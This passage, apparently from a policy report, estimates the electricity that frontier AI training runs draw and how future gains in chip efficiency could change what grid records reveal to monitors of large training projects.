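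The agreement is partly luck, because Grok 4 was trained on H100s, which should need more energy than the reference case unless the training used 8-bit numbers. Dividing its estimated compute by its estimated H100-hours gives 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. That would be 57% utilisation in 16-bit, well above the usual range, but only 29% in 8-bit. Either xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the run or one of the estimates is wrong. Both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

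The power is less certain than the energy, because xAI doubled the size of Colossus in 2025 and EPRI could not tell how many of its chips were running during Grok 4's training. The training would have taken 102 days and drawn an average of 126 MW on 100,000 H100s, or 51 days and 252 MW on 200,000.

Grok 3's run looks more like ordinary 16-bit training on H100s. If Colossus averaged three-quarters of its 150 MW capacity for 120 days, it used about 324 GWh. Estimates of Grok 3's compute range from 4 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which works out to 2.5 to 2.9 pJ per operation. The H100 calculation also gives 2.9 pJ if it uses average power instead of rated power.

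Older hardware needed far more power for the same computation. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, according to EPRI. If the run drew that power for 95 days, each of its 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken about 8.6 pJ. In the reference case, the same run would need only 5 MW.

Some capable models have needed even less power. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with around a tenth of the compute. EPRI estimates that its training drew about 3 MW, so a monitor looking only for 100 MW sites would have missed it.

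EPRI forecasts that the power drawn by a frontier training run will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028. Even at the slower rate, a run would draw more than 400 MW by the end of 2026, nearly twice the reference figure for 10²⁷ FLOP. The disclosures and outside reconstructions of 2026 show no run of that size, but they would not necessarily reveal one.

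### Why the largest sites exceed what one run needs

The largest AI data centres could already supply several such runs at once. Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, was the largest in September 2026, with about 946 MW of IT power. By November, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

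Adding 30% for cooling and power conversion brings Colossus 2 to about 1,230 MW of facility capacity. If it uses 70% of that on average, it draws 860 MW. At 2 pJ per FLOP, it could do 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly four times the largest of the three runs and 37 times the smallest. An estimate based on its chips is almost the same. The site has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, which could do 3.8 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations in that time at 40% utilisation.

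Companies build such large sites because one site can host many jobs at once, including experiments, smaller training runs and inference, and because its owner may divide it among several customers. Training accounts for a minority of the power AI servers use. Smith and colleagues, using information from the market research firm Omdia, assume that its share was about 35% in 2024 and will be about 20% in 2030.

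A large site also gives its operator more choice in how to use it. EPRI reports that Amazon's site for Anthropic was planned to handle a single enormous run, but that Amazon could use it for other work if such runs proved unnecessary. Chips are too expensive to leave idle, so when a run ends the operator uses them for other work. The site's power use then stays fairly steady from month to month, which makes it harder to tell when a training run starts or stops.

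The highest IT power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Companies commit to such sites years before they know how large their next models will be.

A run can also draw more power than any one of its sites, because it can be split across several. Google DeepMind, for example, trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area.

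### Common errors

An H100 is rated at 700 W and 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Dividing the power by the speed gives 0.35 pJ per FLOP, which is 11 times too low for 16-bit training, for three reasons. The facility draws 2.2 times the chip's rated power for each chip, the rated speed is with sparsity and so is twice the speed without it, and training achieves only 40% of that lower speed. Using 0.35 pJ would give 4 MW for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s instead of about 45 MW, an error about as large as the saving from hardware that is ten times as efficient.

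"Utilisation" can also mean different things. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for training servers, but their figure describes how intensively a server works over a year, with active training counted as close to 100%. Using their 80% in the formula instead of 40% would halve the calculated energy per operation. They also warn that they had almost no measured data to check the figure against when they first chose it.

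Blackwell chip counts are easy to misread by a factor of two because each GB200 "superchip" contains two Blackwell chips. An NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 chips. In Epoch AI's experience, an industry source that mentions 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 individual Blackwell chips.

A site uses only 60–80% of its power capacity on average, so treating capacity as consumption overstates the power it draws. However, the published rankings usually give IT power, and Epoch AI finds that cooling and other infrastructure add 20–50% to that. These effects partly cancel out, so a site listed at 100 MW of IT power would draw between 72 and 120 MW on average. The listed figure is an estimate, which Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

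## The same run at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the efficiency

The table shows the facility power each of the three runs would need on more efficient hardware, with each run's compute unchanged and its length fixed at 100 days. The efficiency multiplier applies to the whole facility, including the chips and the cooling pumps.

| Training compute | Today (reference case) | 10 times as efficient | 100 times | 1,000 times |
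|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 23 MW | 2.3 MW | 0.23 MW | 23 kW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 116 MW | 12 MW | 1.2 MW | 116 kW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 231 MW | 23 MW | 2.3 MW | 231 kW |

The uncertainty in today's figures also applies to these estimates. Each would be about half as large for 8-bit training on GB200 racks and about twice as large for 16-bit training on H100s.

With a tenfold gain, the largest run would draw 23 MW, about as much as the cluster that trained GPT-4. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with five buildings of around 30 MW each, so the run would fit in one of them. The middle run would draw 12 MW, about as much as the large hospital and university campuses that Koopmanschap and Barten list among sites with steady loads of around 10 MW. The smallest would draw 2.3 MW, as much as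 1,900 American homes and a little less than EPRI estimates for training DeepSeek-V3. One of the 60 main switchboards at Meta's site could supply this smallest run.

With hardware 100 times more efficient, the middle run would need 1.2 MW, about as much as 960 homes use, and the smallest would need 230 kW. The smallest run would then draw roughly as much power as one rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin chips, which *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts at 190–230 kW.

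After a thousandfold gain, even the largest run would need about as much power as that one rack. The middle run would draw 116 kW, slightly more than the 100 kW site that Koopmanschap and Barten calculate would fit inside a 12-metre container. Millions of mid-size commercial customers have loads like that. The smallest run would draw 23 kW, as much as 19 homes or two of today's eight-chip H100 servers with their cooling.

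### When only part of the facility improves

These figures assume that everything improves together, which a new kind of chip would not achieve on its own. Suppose that a technology makes a share f of the facility's energy use M times more efficient and has no effect on the rest. The facility then needs (1 − f) + f ÷ M of the energy it needed before, so:

whole-facility gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ M)

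Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, originally a rule about how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. If 90% of the energy use improves tenfold, that part falls from 0.9 to 0.09 of the original total. The other 0.1 is unchanged, so the new total is 0.19, a gain of 5.3 times. A hundredfold improvement in the same 90% gives 9.2 times, and a thousandfold improvement gives 9.9. However large the improvement, the gain can't reach 10, because a tenth of the original energy use remains.

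For the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which draws 116 MW today, the difference is large:

| Gain in the part that improves | All of the energy use improves | 90% improves | 50% improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 MW | 22 MW | 64 MW |
| 100 times | 1.2 MW | 12.6 MW | 58 MW |
| 1,000 times | 116 kW | 11.7 MW | 58 MW |

To make a whole facility 100 times as efficient, engineers would have to improve the parts that together use more than 99% of its energy. To make it 1,000 times as efficient, they would have to improve the parts that use more than 99.9%.

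*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that computing equipment takes at most about 90 per cent of a site's power. Meta planned for the same split, allotting 2.7 MW of each 3 MW switchboard to computing equipment and 0.3 MW to cooling and other machinery. Taken literally, f = 0.9 describes a technology that improves all the computing equipment but not the cooling. This understates the savings in cooling, which would need less power as the equipment gave off less heat, and overstates the savings in computing equipment, since few technologies would improve all of it equally.

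A good deal of that equipment's energy goes into moving data. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model of the energy used in training and running AI, gives figures for the A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100. One 16-bit operation in the chip's matrix circuits takes 0.7 pJ, while fetching a single byte from main memory takes 105 pJ. A 16-bit number is two bytes, so fetching one takes as much energy as 300 operations. Chips avoid most of this energy use by keeping numbers close to the arithmetic circuits and reusing them many times.

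Some data movement is unavoidable. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the energy that a B200 used for a large matrix multiplication, the kind of calculation that dominates training. Moving data took 17.9% of the total. Reading from a cache shared across the chip accounted for 8% of the total, and the rest went on fetching data from memory, passing it between the chip's two halves and delivering it to the processors. This movement did not slow the calculation, because it happened during the arithmetic, but it still used energy.

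The site also loses energy when it converts electricity from the grid's high voltage to the roughly one volt that a chip needs. Mughees and colleagues put the losses at 2–3% in the site's distribution equipment, 2–4% in the backup power supply, 4–6% in the rack's power supply and 8–12% in the regulators next to the chip. Together, these losses total 15–23% of the electricity before it reaches the chip's circuits. Like cooling, conversion losses shrink when the chips draw less power, though not always in proportion.

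The rest of the server, including its ordinary processors and fans, uses the remainder. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard H100 server has 12 fan modules, and that meters count the fans' power as computing even though it is used for cooling.

Arithmetic uses a surprisingly small share of a facility's power. In a Blackwell facility, 41% of the power reaches the AI chips using Epoch AI's overheads, or 64% using SemiAnalysis's. If moving data takes 17.9% of the chips' power, at most 34–53% of the facility's power is left for arithmetic, and some of this is background power that the chips draw whatever they are doing. The A100 figure suggests an even smaller share. If an H100, like the A100, needs 0.7 pJ for the arithmetic in each operation, that is only 18% of the 3.9 pJ its facility uses per operation.

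Even if arithmetic used no energy, the facility would therefore be at most 1.5 to 2.1 times as efficient, and the middle run would need 55–77 MW. Less heat would also reduce the power needed for cooling, but the site would still draw tens of megawatts.

This problem is especially severe for optical and analogue computers. They can do arithmetic with very little energy, but they must convert digital numbers into light or voltages and then convert the results back. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) reports that these converters use more power than any other component in many practical analogue designs. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that conversion and memory traffic can dominate a system's energy use even when the optical part is highly efficient. A chip that multiplies numbers with a thousandth of the energy could therefore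 barely reduce a facility's power use.

The formula treats the parts of a system as independent, but improving one part can reduce the work that other parts do. Karfakis and colleagues simulated training a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s and doubled the chips' arithmetic speed, memory speed or memory capacity, one at a time. With the software setup unchanged, none of these changes saved more than 6% of the energy. When they also let the software divide the work differently, doubling the memory capacity saved 28%, because the chips no longer had to discard intermediate results and recalculate them. Savings of this size would help, but are far too small to close the gap between a gain of 10 and a gain of 1,000.

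### Using more time instead

A developer can also cut power without new hardware by training for longer. Spreading a run over a year instead of 100 days cuts its power by a factor of 3.65. On today's hardware, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then draw about 6 MW.

| Training compute, over one year | Today | 10 times as efficient | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.3 MW | 0.63 MW | 63 kW | 6.3 kW |
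| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 32 MW | 3.2 MW | 0.32 MW | 32 kW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 63 MW | 6.3 MW | 0.63 MW | 63 kW |

The run still uses 56 GWh, but it needs about 3,200 GB200 chips instead of 11,600, so the site is cheaper to build. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the construction cost of a 1 GW AI data centre at $35–60 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, a 23 MW site would cost $0.8–1.4 billion and a 6.3 MW site $220–380 million.

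A longer run can substitute for greater efficiency only up to a point. Matching a tenfold gain would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and matching a hundredfold gain would take 27 years.

Even a one-year run has a drawback, because the technology improves while it is under way. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) modelled this in *The longest training run* as a choice of when to start. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline. Waiting lets it buy better chips but leaves less time to use them. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of 1 ÷ g years yields the most computation by the deadline. They used a rate of 0.281 for hardware, which gives about 3.6 years.

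Better algorithms add to the benefit of waiting to start a run, since a developer usually has to choose its methods at the start. Including algorithmic progress lowers the limit on the run's length to 1.2 years. If the budget is also growing and the developer cannot add chips during the run, the limit is 6.5 months.

Epoch AI's more recent limit of about nine months is based on updated estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. As continuous rates, these are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, and 1 ÷ 1.40 years is 8.6 months. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique on LessWrong, recalculated the limits with a newer estimate of algorithmic progress and got results from 5.4 to 42.6 months, depending on what the model includes.

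The same reasoning applies to power. A developer that wants the result of a 10²⁶ FLOP run a year from now could start today and draw 6.3 MW for the whole year, or wait 265 days and then train for 100 days. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the later run would need only 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and if chips also become 40% more efficient a year, it would draw about 8 MW. Starting today would therefore reduce the power needed by only about a fifth. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, the later run would draw 11 MW, so starting today would make a bigger difference.

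This comparison assumes that the developer can get the new chips and algorithms. A secret project gains little by waiting if export controls have cut it off from new chips or if it has no access to other companies' methods, so a long run suits it better. An agreement that capped everyone else's training would also slow the project's rivals.

Commercial developers pay heavily to avoid delay. For AI data centres in the continental United States, getting power quickly matters more than getting it cheaply, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). Such a developer would probably not stretch a 100-day run to a year just to save electricity.

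Sevilla and colleagues add that breakdowns make long runs less attractive. Meta, for example, could not keep an earlier model training for more than a day or two at a time on 128 servers. This objection is weaker for a long run on a small cluster, because a quarter of the chips running for four times as long uses the same number of chip-days and should have roughly as many failures.

### Faster chips or lower-power chips

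A tenfold gain in efficiency can come from chips that work ten times as fast on the same power, or at the same speed on a tenth of the power. Both bring a run of 10²⁶ FLOP down to 2.3 MW, but the sites would be very different. The table starts from 11,600 GB200s, each accounting for about 2,000 W of facility power.

| Whole-facility gain | Facility power | If chips become faster | If chips use less power |
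|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 MW | 11,600 chips at 2,000 W | 11,600 chips at 2,000 W |
| 10 times | 2.3 MW | 1,160 chips at 2,000 W | 11,600 chips at 200 W |
| 100 times | 0.23 MW | 116 chips at 2,000 W | 11,600 chips at 20 W |
| 1,000 times | 23 kW | 12 chips at 2,000 W | 11,600 chips at 2 W |

So far the industry has mostly made chips faster and let their power draw rise. EPRI reports that the B200 draws 42% more power than the H100 but performs 127% more operations per second.

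Developers have good reason to prefer speed. Ardestani and colleagues say that Meta's main aim is to fit as much computing as possible into a fixed supply of power, because its chips and buildings cost far more than its electricity. Chips doing heavy matrix work also tend to run at their power limit, so a calculation's running time is roughly its energy divided by that limit, as Liu and colleagues point out. When they rewrote the software for one large multiplication to use 5.6% less energy than the best standard version, the chip finished about 5% sooner rather than drawing less power.

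Operators can get somewhat more computing from the same power supply by running current chips below their maximum power. Meta found that it got the most by limiting each GB200 to 80%. Each chip was slower, but the site could power enough extra chips to more than make up for it.

Very low-power chips would need more efficient connections as well as more efficient arithmetic. Meta gives each GB200 a network connection of 800 gigabits a second for training. At the 8 pJ per bit that Karfakis and colleagues use for links between chips, that connection would draw 6.4 W at full speed, more than three times the 2 W available to each chip after a thousandfold gain. Using more chips to make up for slower ones would add to the problem because, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains, a run with more chips has to move more data every second.

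Lower-power chips would leave much more to observe than faster ones. In Meta's layout, 11,600 GB200s would fill about 320 computing racks and need another 640 racks of cooling equipment, because the buildings have no liquid cooling of their own. If the chips drew a hundredth of the power, Meta could remove most of the cooling racks and pack the others more tightly, but it would still need a hall for the computers. It would also have to buy all 11,600 chips, and the suppliers, shippers and customs officers who handled them would have records of the order.

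Twelve very fast chips would fit in part of one rack and could arrive in a single delivery. A register that counted chips would record only 12, while one that measured computing capacity, for instance in H100-equivalents, would record the same total as for today's 11,600 chips.

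## How soon gains of 10, 100 or 1,000 times could arrive

If AI chips keep improving at their recent pace, a tenfold gain in energy efficiency will take 7 to 10 years, a hundredfold gain 14 to 20, and a thousandfold gain 21 to 30. Conventional chips may reach their physical limits before the thousandfold gain. Developers who train with less precise numbers could get the tenfold gain much sooner.

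### The two trends

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast chips are improving. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers the leading chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers a wider set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 and finds that efficiency doubled every three years, or 26% a year. The waiting time follows from the rate:

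years needed = log(gain) ÷ log(1 + yearly improvement)

| Gain | At 40% a year | At 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 years (2033) | 10 years (2036) |
| 100 times | 14 years (2040) | 20 years (2046) |
| 1,000 times | 21 years (2047) | 30 years (2056) |

The faster trend is based on only nine chips, and its confidence interval is 30% to 60% a year, so a tenfold gain could be 5 to 9 years away. EPRI considers the slower trend statistically more robust but possibly less representative of the chips that frontier developers buy. Recent gains vary too widely to settle which trend is the better guide. Nvidia's B200 improved on the H100's efficiency by the equivalent of 27% a year, while Google's TPU v6 was 67% more efficient than a chip released just over a year earlier.

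Computers became about 55% more efficient each year between 1950 and 2000, but only about 30% a year after that. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a higher rate of 40% a year for leading chips, but the doubling time it quotes, 2.7 years, works out to 29%.

The dates in the table are for the best new chips, but developers keep using older ones. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A secret project that couldn't buy new chips might lag further behind.

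The trends also describe the chip alone, and a whole facility gains as much only if everything else improves as fast. EPRI sees limited room for savings elsewhere. Removing all of the server's overhead would at most halve the power, which is equivalent to two to three years of chip progress. Perfect utilisation would improve efficiency by a factor of about 2.5. Google could save only about another 9% on cooling and power conversion. Even if engineers achieved all of this, the combined gain would be five- or sixfold, and they could not repeat it.

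### Gains from lower precision

Lower precision has already brought several large gains in chip speed. In 2023 Epoch AI found that AI chips were, on average, about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with ordinary 32-bit numbers, 13 times as fast with 8-bit and 18 times as fast with 4-bit. Some of this speedup came from new circuits built for matrix multiplication rather than from the smaller numbers.

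A developer can make each of these switches only once, so EPRI counts them separately from the underlying trend. It averages the 26% and 40% figures to get 33% a year, then adds a doubling, spread over five years, for the move from 16-bit to 8-bit training. That raises the rate to 52% until the move is complete. At 33% a year, a one-off doubling brings forward the date of every later gain by 2.4 years.

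The specifications of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, show how much recent progress depends on precision. Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, or 2,500 W per chip. At 40% utilisation, the all-in energy compares with earlier generations as follows:

| Chip | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 3.9 pJ per FLOP | 2.0 pJ per FLOP |
| GB200 (2024) | 1.9 pJ per FLOP | 0.94 pJ per FLOP |
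| Rubin (2026) | 1.6 pJ per FLOP | 0.36 pJ per FLOP |

Over four years, efficiency rose 2.5-fold (26% a year) for 16-bit arithmetic and 5.5-fold (53% a year) for 8-bit. Rubin's 16-bit gain over the GB200 is small at best. If a rack of 72 Rubin chips draws 190–230 kW, as Mughees and colleagues report, 16-bit training takes 1.6 to 2.0 picojoules per FLOP, not counting cooling.

At 8-bit precision, Rubin is 5.6 times as efficient as the reference case, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would draw about 4 MW instead of 23 MW. If chips then improve by 26–40% a year, the tenfold gain arrives in about 2028 or 2029 instead of 2033 or later. The Rubin figure is based on the vendor's own specifications, and real sites may do somewhat worse.

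Nvidia's headline claims are much larger, but they are about running finished models. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims up to 50 times more output per megawatt for Blackwell than for the H100's generation, and up to 10 times more for Rubin than for Blackwell. For training, Nvidia projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many chips as the GB200 to train a model with 10 trillion parameters in a month. Each Rubin chip needs more power, so total power would fall about threefold.

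On paper, 4-bit training on Rubin would take 0.18 pJ per FLOP, 11 times better than the reference case, but developers cannot yet do everything in 4-bit. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. When every layer used 4-bit arithmetic, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. It stayed stable when they kept the last 15% of the network in 16-bit. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short test can make a method look better than it is.

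Nvidia used a similar approach to train a much larger model, with 55 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes this as the largest demonstration of stable 4-bit training that the company knows of. The model's training loss stayed within about 0.4% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifteenth of the smallest of the three runs considered here.

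Keeping some layers in 16-bit removes much of the gain from 4-bit. Rubin's maximum speed is 8.75 times higher in 4-bit than in 16-bit, but if 15% of the arithmetic stays in 16-bit, the whole calculation runs only about four times as fast as it would entirely in 16-bit. That is slightly slower than running it all in 8-bit. Small models may gain even less. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an overall speedup of only about 20% over 16-bit training for a model with 4 billion parameters.

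Reducing training precision below 4 bits offers little gain. *QuEST* (2025) presents a method that can train models with 1-bit numbers, but finds that 4-bit numbers give the best results for a given amount of computing. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that 4 to 8 bits is the most cost-effective precision. Lower precision could therefore supply much of the first tenfold gain, but the second and third would have to come almost entirely from better hardware.

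### How far conventional chips can improve

Erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, a physical limit known as Landauer's principle. Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Ordinary circuits erase bits all the time. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum erases information about which numbers it added.

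Today's hardware uses far more energy than this bound requires. Even if each floating-point operation erased 3,000 bits, the minimum would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 230,000 times less than the 2 pJ of the reference case. Chips will reach practical limits long before they reach this bound.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated those practical limits for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's digital chips. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

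energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × wire length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

They gave each quantity a range. For instance, a 4-bit operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches, and the minimum energy per switch is 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound, because a transistor operating at the bound would make too many errors. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They then drew random values from these ranges many times.

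The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so dividing by 16 converts this to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times as many as an H100 performs. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. EPRI adopted a similar range in 2025, with the same median of about 200, and expected no chip to reach even the low end for at least a decade.

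Two of the assumptions are generous. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, although fetching numbers from memory takes a lot of energy. They also assume that designers can remove much of the circuitry around the arithmetic. They estimate that an H100 has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs.

The estimate applies only to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from processing and lose the energy of each switch as heat. A technology that departs from one of these assumptions could achieve larger gains.

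The 207-fold figure is for an H100 chip alone, while the reference case covers a whole facility. At its rated power and maximum speed, a GB200 chip uses 0.48 pJ per 16-bit operation, while its facility uses 1.9 pJ, or 3.9 times as much. If that ratio held, chips at the central limit would cut the facility's energy use to 0.013 pJ per operation, a gain of about 150 times over the reference case. The factor of five either way gives a range of 30 to 750 times.

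A tenfold gain is therefore well within reach, and a hundredfold gain is slightly more likely than not to be possible. A thousandfold gain is outside the range for 16-bit training. Training entirely in 4-bit could in theory make up the difference, since the arithmetic might take as little as a sixteenth of the energy, but nobody has yet successfully trained a large model this way.

If chip efficiency improved by 40% a year from the H100's release, it would reach the central estimate of the efficiency limit in about 2038. At 26% a year, it would get there in about 2045. The dates for a thousandfold gain, 2047 at the faster rate and 2056 at the slower one, therefore assume that the trend continues past the point where it would probably have stopped. Progress could also slow well before the limit.

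### Claims for other kinds of hardware

Some researchers hope to get past these limits with a different kind of machine. The claimed gains can be enormous, but they are mostly for tasks other than the matrix multiplication that dominates training, and none of the work described here involved training a large model.

| Hardware | Claimed gain | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic | No established figure for a whole system | Multiplication with light, often without the cost of conversion |
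| Analogue | No established figure for a whole system | Multiplication with voltages or currents, often without the cost of conversion |
| Superconducting | About 1,000 times, with ideal cooling | A single switch in an 8-bit adder |
| Reversible | No fixed figure, since energy falls as the circuit slows down | Logic circuits |
| Thermodynamic | 10,000 to 1,000,000 times | Simulated inference |

Thermodynamic computers have the largest reported efficiency gains. They use random physical fluctuations to draw samples from a probability distribution, which some image generators need to do. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which such a machine does certain inference tasks with a ten-thousandth to a millionth of the energy a GPU (a conventional AI chip) would use.

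Comparisons like this depend heavily on the task. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), for example, measures an A100 generating 3.56 billion random numbers per joule. A naturally random machine could easily beat that, but generating random numbers is a tiny part of training a language model. The field is also very young, as the title of *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (2026) suggests.

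Superconducting circuits have at least been measured in hardware. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment on an 8-bit adder that lost 24 kT per junction, the superconducting equivalent of a transistor. At 4 kelvin, that is 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Even a perfect refrigerator would use about 74 joules to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, so the total is closer to 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Ho and colleagues put the switching energy of today's CMOS gates at 10⁻¹⁶ joules or more, so the gain would still be about 1,000 times. Real refrigerators need several times more energy than a perfect one, and the calculation leaves out memory and the electronics outside the cold chamber.

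Designs for running AI on superconducting circuits are still small. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) presents one that generates tiny pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects. The design is 32 to 51 times smaller than a more conventional superconducting one and needs about a thousandth of the memory bandwidth, but it takes longer per picture. None of these figures is a comparison of its energy use with a GPU's.

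Reversible computing avoids Landauer's bound by not erasing information. The circuit undoes each calculation after using the result, recovering most of the energy that would otherwise be lost as heat. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, says this trades speed for energy roughly one to one. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) says the converted chip is also likely to be larger.

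If a developer made each operation ten times more efficient by running it ten times more slowly, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would draw 2.3 MW instead of 23 MW, but it would need 116,000 chips instead of 11,600 to finish in 100 days. Monitors would find the project harder to detect from its electricity use but easier to detect from its chip purchases.

Photonic and analogue chips still lose much of their advantage when they convert numbers to light or voltages and back. There is no trend from which to predict when a breakthrough might come in any of these technologies. None is likely to be used to train a frontier model in the next five years, but an agreement meant to last for decades would have to allow for the possibility.

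### Why the largest runs still draw more power

Chips already became about ten times as efficient between 2018 and 2025, improving by 40% a year, but this did not make training runs any easier to hide. Compute grew so much faster than efficiency that the power of the largest training runs rose 2.2-fold a year, or about 250-fold in total.

The power that AI chips need has grown in line with spending on them. Epoch AI finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of AI chips draws about as much power today as it did before. If companies spend ten times as much on chips, they need roughly ten times as much power, however efficient those chips are.

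Efficiency may even encourage growth in compute. When something takes less energy, people often do so much more of it that total energy use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Axios' *Nvidia's race to outpace physics* (2026) applies the idea to AI. EPRI warns that a breakthrough in chip efficiency could speed up the growth in compute instead of reducing power, especially if companies were short of electricity. But it also notes that a bigger run needs more data and more preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare even when the chips are available. A sudden jump in efficiency could therefore reduce the power of the largest runs for a while.

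EPRI projects that the largest runs will draw 4–16 GW by 2030 if past trends continue. The largest American power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky. EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply that much power to a run, and it expects compute growth to slow by the 2030s at the latest.

It therefore matters whether a run in a later year repeats one of today's or is the leading run of that year. The table shows the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, which draws 116 MW today, repeated seven years from now, when the whole facility is ten times as efficient.

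| Run in 2033 | Training compute | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Today's run, repeated | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 MW |
| Leading run, if compute grows 40% a year | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 116 MW |
| Leading run, if compute doubles every year | 6.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.5 GW |
| Leading run, if compute quadruples every year | 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 190 GW |

The last row is not a realistic forecast, since all of American industry used an average of only 120 GW in 2025, but it shows why compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. For runs of a fixed length, the leading run's power draw will fall only if its compute grows more slowly than efficiency improves.

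That may already be close to happening for some of the best models. Anthropic's 2026 models are far more capable than GPT-4, yet training most of them may have taken no more power than the roughly 22 MW that GPT-4's cluster drew. The 250-fold growth describes the largest runs, so a monitor who assumed every frontier model followed that trend would look for sites that were much too big.

Merely matching the abilities of today's models would be even easier, because better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed. If they reduce it two- to threefold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the power needed falls by a factor of 2.8 to 4.2 a year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about two years and a thousandfold reduction five to seven.

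## What utilities and regulators notice

The more power a site needs, the more people generally learn about it. In the United States, a new 100 MW data centre requires a formal request, engineering studies and often the construction of new high-voltage equipment, all of which leave records. A 100 kW site may need only an ordinary commercial connection. The rules for sites between these sizes are changing quickly because data centres are straining the grid. These rules determine what a monitor could learn from the records, though none of them is meant to find secret AI projects.

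### How a large load joins the grid

A customer that wants tens of megawatts first asks for a connection, stating the site's location, its peak power demand and when it will need the power. Engineers then simulate the effect on the network, including whether any lines would overload and what would happen if the site suddenly disconnected. If the network needs new equipment, the site may have to wait for it before running at full power. A monitor with access to these requests would know about a large site before it used any electricity.

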